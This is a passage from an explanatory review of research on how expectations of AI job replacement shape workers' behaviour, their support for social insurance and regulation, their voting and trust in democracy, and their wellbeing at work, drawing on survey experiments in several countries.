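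Workers can also protect themselves by withholding knowledge from their employer, who could use records of their work to train AI. *Labor as Capital* showed some of 1,039 employed Americans a short video about this possibility. The paper argues from a formal model that reluctance to share knowledge is a rational response to the threat. In the model, letting each worker sell their own data can backfire, because each sale weakens other workers' bargaining position.

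### Telling workers that AI will replace 14% or 47% of jobs

Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in the United States and Japan to test whether expecting more job losses changes what people do. They reported it in *Expecting Job Replacement by GenAI*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks. In May and June 2024, full-time employees aged 20 to 59 estimated the share of jobs that generative AI would replace within one, five and ten years. They were then randomly assigned to read that a well-known study put the share at either 14% or 47%. Afterwards they gave their estimates again and answered questions about the economy, their own job and their interest in AI. The analysis covers 2,399 Americans and 1,726 Japanese.

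Most people kept their one-year estimate (70% in Japan and 55% in the United States). The paper's results imply that reading a figure of 47% instead of 14% raised the average one-year estimate by only about 1 percentage point in Japan and 0.7 points in the United States, and the average ten-year estimate by about 3.6 and 2.3 points.

The researchers then calculated how people's other answers changed for each extra percentage point of jobs they expected AI to replace within a year. The ranges in the table come from the paper's standard errors.

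| Change for each extra point of expected replacement | Japan (95% range) | United States (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Share who want to use generative AI at work, in points | +4.9 (+0.9 to +8.8) | −0.4 (−4.9 to +4.1) |
| Share who want to learn about it, in points | +2.7 (−3.1 to +8.5) | −8.1 (−23.6 to +7.4) |
| Expected demand for their own job in a year, on a scale from 0 to 100 | +0.5 (−3.5 to +4.5) | −3.4 (−7.0 to +0.1) |
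| Expected inflation in a year, in points | +0.26 (−0.01 to +0.53) | −0.07 (−0.40 to +0.26) |

In Japan, the prospect of more job losses made people keener to use AI. Of those who read the higher job-loss figure, 75% wanted to use it, compared with 70% of those who read the lower one. Aoki and colleagues suggest that Japanese workers saw using AI as a way to reduce their own risk. Few of them already used it, so more could start. Americans showed no such change, and neither country showed a clear change in willingness to learn.

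Americans who expected more replacement also came to expect less demand for their own job, though the result falls just short of statistical significance. The higher figure raised their one-year estimates of replacement by only 0.7 points, so it lowered expected demand by only about 2 points out of 100. People in Japan came to expect slightly higher inflation, perhaps because they thought companies would invest more.

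Among American graduates, each extra point of expected replacement lowered expected demand by 8.3 points, while there was no clear change among other Americans. Expected replacement affected forecasts of inflation, investment and growth about equally among people with higher and lower incomes. However, the participants were full-time employees in mostly professional and office jobs, and the Americans earned more than $90,000 on average, so those with lower incomes were not necessarily poor. The breakdowns do not cover race or disability.

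The experiment gives stronger evidence that a single forecast changes little than that it has any particular effect. The researchers estimated effects for many outcomes, time horizons and groups, so some of the statistically significant results are probably due to chance. Their main comparison is between two forecasts of job losses, so it does not show how people react when they first hear that AI may replace jobs. They did not ask whether people would spend less or save more, and workers with no money to spare could not save more even if they were frightened.

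### Do people at risk want more social insurance?

Political economists usually expect people at risk of losing their job to want more generous benefits, for the same reason that people in flood-prone houses want flood insurance. Suppose a government pays an extra amount *B* to everyone who loses a job and spreads the cost equally among workers. If a worker's own risk is *p* and the average risk is *q*, the worker's expected gain is

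$$pB - qB = (p - q)B$$

When the average risk of job loss is 10%, a worker with a 20% risk gains $100 on average from each extra $1,000 of benefit, and a worker with a 5% risk loses $50. The lower-risk worker may still support the policy, because losing a large part of their income would hurt much more than paying a small tax. On this theory, anything that makes people think their own risk has risen should increase their support for benefits.

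Haslberger and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found that in most studies, people more exposed to technological change were more likely to favour benefits or redistribution. Few studies found them keener on training, and some found them less keen. But people in jobs that machines can do often earn less, so they would gain from redistribution whether or not they feared losing work.

Experiments that only gave people information have mostly failed to find the predicted effect. Baobao Zhang, a political scientist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran three of them. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019), raising awareness of automation did not increase support for policies to prepare workers for it. Zhang's information did change people's beliefs about the risks, as Haslberger and his co-authors note, so the experiments did not fail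 just because people ignored it.

*Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) compared three groups of people in Spain: those prompted to think about new technology in the workplace, those prompted to think about other worries about work, and those given no prompt. Thinking about technology did not make people want more compensation, but it raised support for slowing technological change. Few Spaniards supported slowing it to begin with, and most thought new technology was good for their workplace. The survey predates ChatGPT.

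*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment with a similar result. Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of language models performing the main task of the workers' own occupation. The videos affected support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for ordinary redistribution.

People may prefer slower change because a benefit replaces only their pay. Jacobs expresses this by calculating the guaranteed income, *T*\*, that would persuade someone to give up their job:

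$$T^* = M + \frac{N_W - N_{NW}}{\alpha}$$

Here *M* is the person's pay, *α* is how much they value extra money, and *N*<sub>W</sub> and *N*<sub>NW</sub> are the non-financial rewards, such as purpose or company, that they would have with and without the job. If these rewards are greater with the job, even a benefit payment equal to their full pay leaves them worse off. Slowing the technology would protect both their pay and these other rewards.

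In Jacobs' survey, most workers would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their pay, but 20% would refuse even 120% of their pay. This share hardly varied with household income, at 21% of low-income, 18% of middle-income and 22% of high-income workers. So the attachment to work that the trainee technicians in Bangalore described extends beyond people with rewarding, well-paid careers. However, Jacobs asked about leaving by choice, and people may feel differently about being replaced.

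### What political messages change

In late 2024, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to test how people respond when politicians talk about AI. They randomly assigned most respondents to read an invented politician's statement about automation and AI. In the optimistic version, the politician promised new jobs and support for the technology. In the pessimistic version, the politician warned of job losses and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined the two. All respondents then said whether politicians should intervene and gave reasons.

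| Statement | Change in share who wanted politicians to intervene | Change in share who mentioned job losses |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −2.9 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | +5.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +12.1 points |

Among people who read no statement, 64% already wanted intervention. Reading the pessimistic version raised the share modestly, to about 71%.

Support for particular policies did not follow fear as closely. All three statements, even the optimistic one, raised readers' support for redistribution by a similar amount. Fear can't explain that, and people may have become more willing to support a policy once they had thought about the subject. But readers of the pessimistic statement supported taxing robots more than readers of the optimistic one did, which fits the Spanish finding that people worried about technology want to restrain it.

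Experiments have produced mixed results. In the one described by Naked Capitalism, fear of automation made workers want higher taxes and more redistribution, as the insurance theory predicts. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in the United States and Germany scientific findings on how automation was likely to affect work. This reduced their concern, but it raised some people's demand for policy and lowered others', depending on what they had believed before. An average effect near zero, like Zhang's, could therefore hide opposite changes in two groups.

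People may also want different things for themselves than for others. Heinrich and Witko argue in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence* that both self-interest and concern for society as a whole probably shape views on regulating AI. In the British ChatGPT experiment, support for training rose without any rise in personal fear, which suggests that fear is not necessary for policy views to change.

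These experiments provide little evidence about disadvantaged people. Battiston and colleagues took low income into account, but their main results are averages across all participants. The British experiment compared graduates with non-graduates, but the groups were small. The insurance theory should matter most for people without savings, so researchers would need to test whether they react more strongly than others to the same information.

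### Voting and trust in democracy

There is little sign so far that fear of AI increases support for the populist right, although earlier research in Europe and the United States linked that support to the threat of automation. Among 5,295 workers in the four countries Jacobs studied, those who thought AI was likely to replace them were no more likely than others to plan to vote for a right-wing or populist party. In the United Kingdom, they were also no more likely to think the political and economic system was "rigged".

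Expecting AI to harm a whole industry seems to matter more. British workers who thought AI would damage jobs in their industry were more likely to call the system rigged, and some of them also favoured more redistribution. Jacobs stresses that he can't tell whether the fear or the distrust came first, and people who already distrust the system may expect AI to make things worse.

He also ran the four-country comparisons separately for low-, middle- and high-income households. The difference between workers who valued their job mainly for pay and those who valued it for other reasons was at least as large in high-income households as in low-income ones, so poverty doesn't seem to explain it. His published models do not account for race or disability, and this part of the analysis covers only people with a job.

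*Perceiving AI as labor replacing reduces democratic legitimacy* (2026) provides causal evidence on trust in democracy from two experiments, with 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States. Some participants read an account of AI replacing workers, and others read an account of AI creating work. Those who read about replacement reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and were less willing to take part in politics concerning AI. Since the comparison was with a hopeful account, some of the difference may come from hope raising trust rather than fear lowering it.

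LMU Munich's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* describes the same team's analysis of more than 37,000 survey responses from 38 European countries. In most of those countries, the prevailing view was that AI destroys more jobs than it creates.

Battiston and colleagues also found that reading about AI may discourage political action. They offered participants a choice of three real petitions on Change.org. Reading an optimistic or balanced statement lowered willingness to sign by about 3 percentage points. About 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. Polls that ask what people intend to do about AI could therefore greatly overstate how many will act.

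Some workers may blame other causes for the insecurity that technology creates. *Misattributed blame* argues that people under economic pressure often misjudge its source and turn against globalisation, so they demand policies that do little for them. If so, correcting the mistake should change their minds. But Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that in Zhang's studies, people told that automation was a much greater threat to jobs did not change their opposition to trade and immigration. Either the blame has other causes or one piece of information is not enough to change it.

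### Wellbeing at work

Gallup's panel provides the best evidence on wellbeing because it allows Makridis to compare the same workers at different times. When workers thought technology was at least somewhat likely to eliminate their job within five years, their engagement was 0.20 standard deviations lower than when they did not, their job satisfaction was 0.19 lower and their burnout was 0.18 higher. They were also 4.1 percentage points more likely to be actively looking for another job.

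These differences are modest. If engagement scores follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.20 standard deviations would put a previously average worker below about 58% of workers. About 19% of employees had this fear in early 2026, so even if the fear caused the whole 4.1-point difference in job seeking, it would add only about 0.8 percentage points to the share of all employees looking for work (0.19 × 4.1).

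Comparing the same workers at different times rules out a gloomy personality as the cause, but a restructuring could make staff both more afraid and more exhausted. Burnout could also cause the fear by making people more pessimistic about their prospects. Gallup's article presents the results as what fear "costs" an employer, but the evidence doesn't establish that fear is the cause.

Makridis gives no separate figures for low-income, minority or disabled workers. Fear might harm their wellbeing more, since losing a job would be harder on them, yet prompt less job searching if they see few alternatives. An average across all workers could hide both effects. The comparison also covers only people in work, so it can't show how people fare after losing a job they had feared losing.

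### Distrust for other reasons

Disadvantaged people may distrust AI for reasons unrelated to losing work, such as the harm Haimson thinks it has already done to transgender, nonbinary and disabled people. If that harm explains their distrust, retraining and job guarantees would do little to reduce it. Haimson argues that people should know when an employer or public body is using AI on them and be able to refuse without penalty.

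Job fear does not seem to determine a group's general view of AI either. Black workers in the United States are more likely than white workers to expect AI to replace them, yet Black Americans tend to view AI more favourably. This is also hard to reconcile with Haimson's explanation, given the racial bias in many AI systems.

Still, unfair treatment may matter, as Mun and colleagues found that people who often experienced discrimination were less accepting of AI. The two explanations also overlap, because a disabled applicant rejected by biased hiring software may fear both the bias and the loss of work.

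Separating these concerns would require an experiment that raises each one on its own. *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences*, a registered study, does this by giving each participant one of six kinds of information, including material on job disruption, algorithmic bias and privacy. It then measures their willingness to use AI and to retrain, and their views on policy. Comparing the effects among minorities would require a very large sample or one that oversamples them. If 3,000 people took part and 12% were Black, about 60 Black participants would receive each kind of information, and the margin of error on a difference between two of these groups would be about 18 points.
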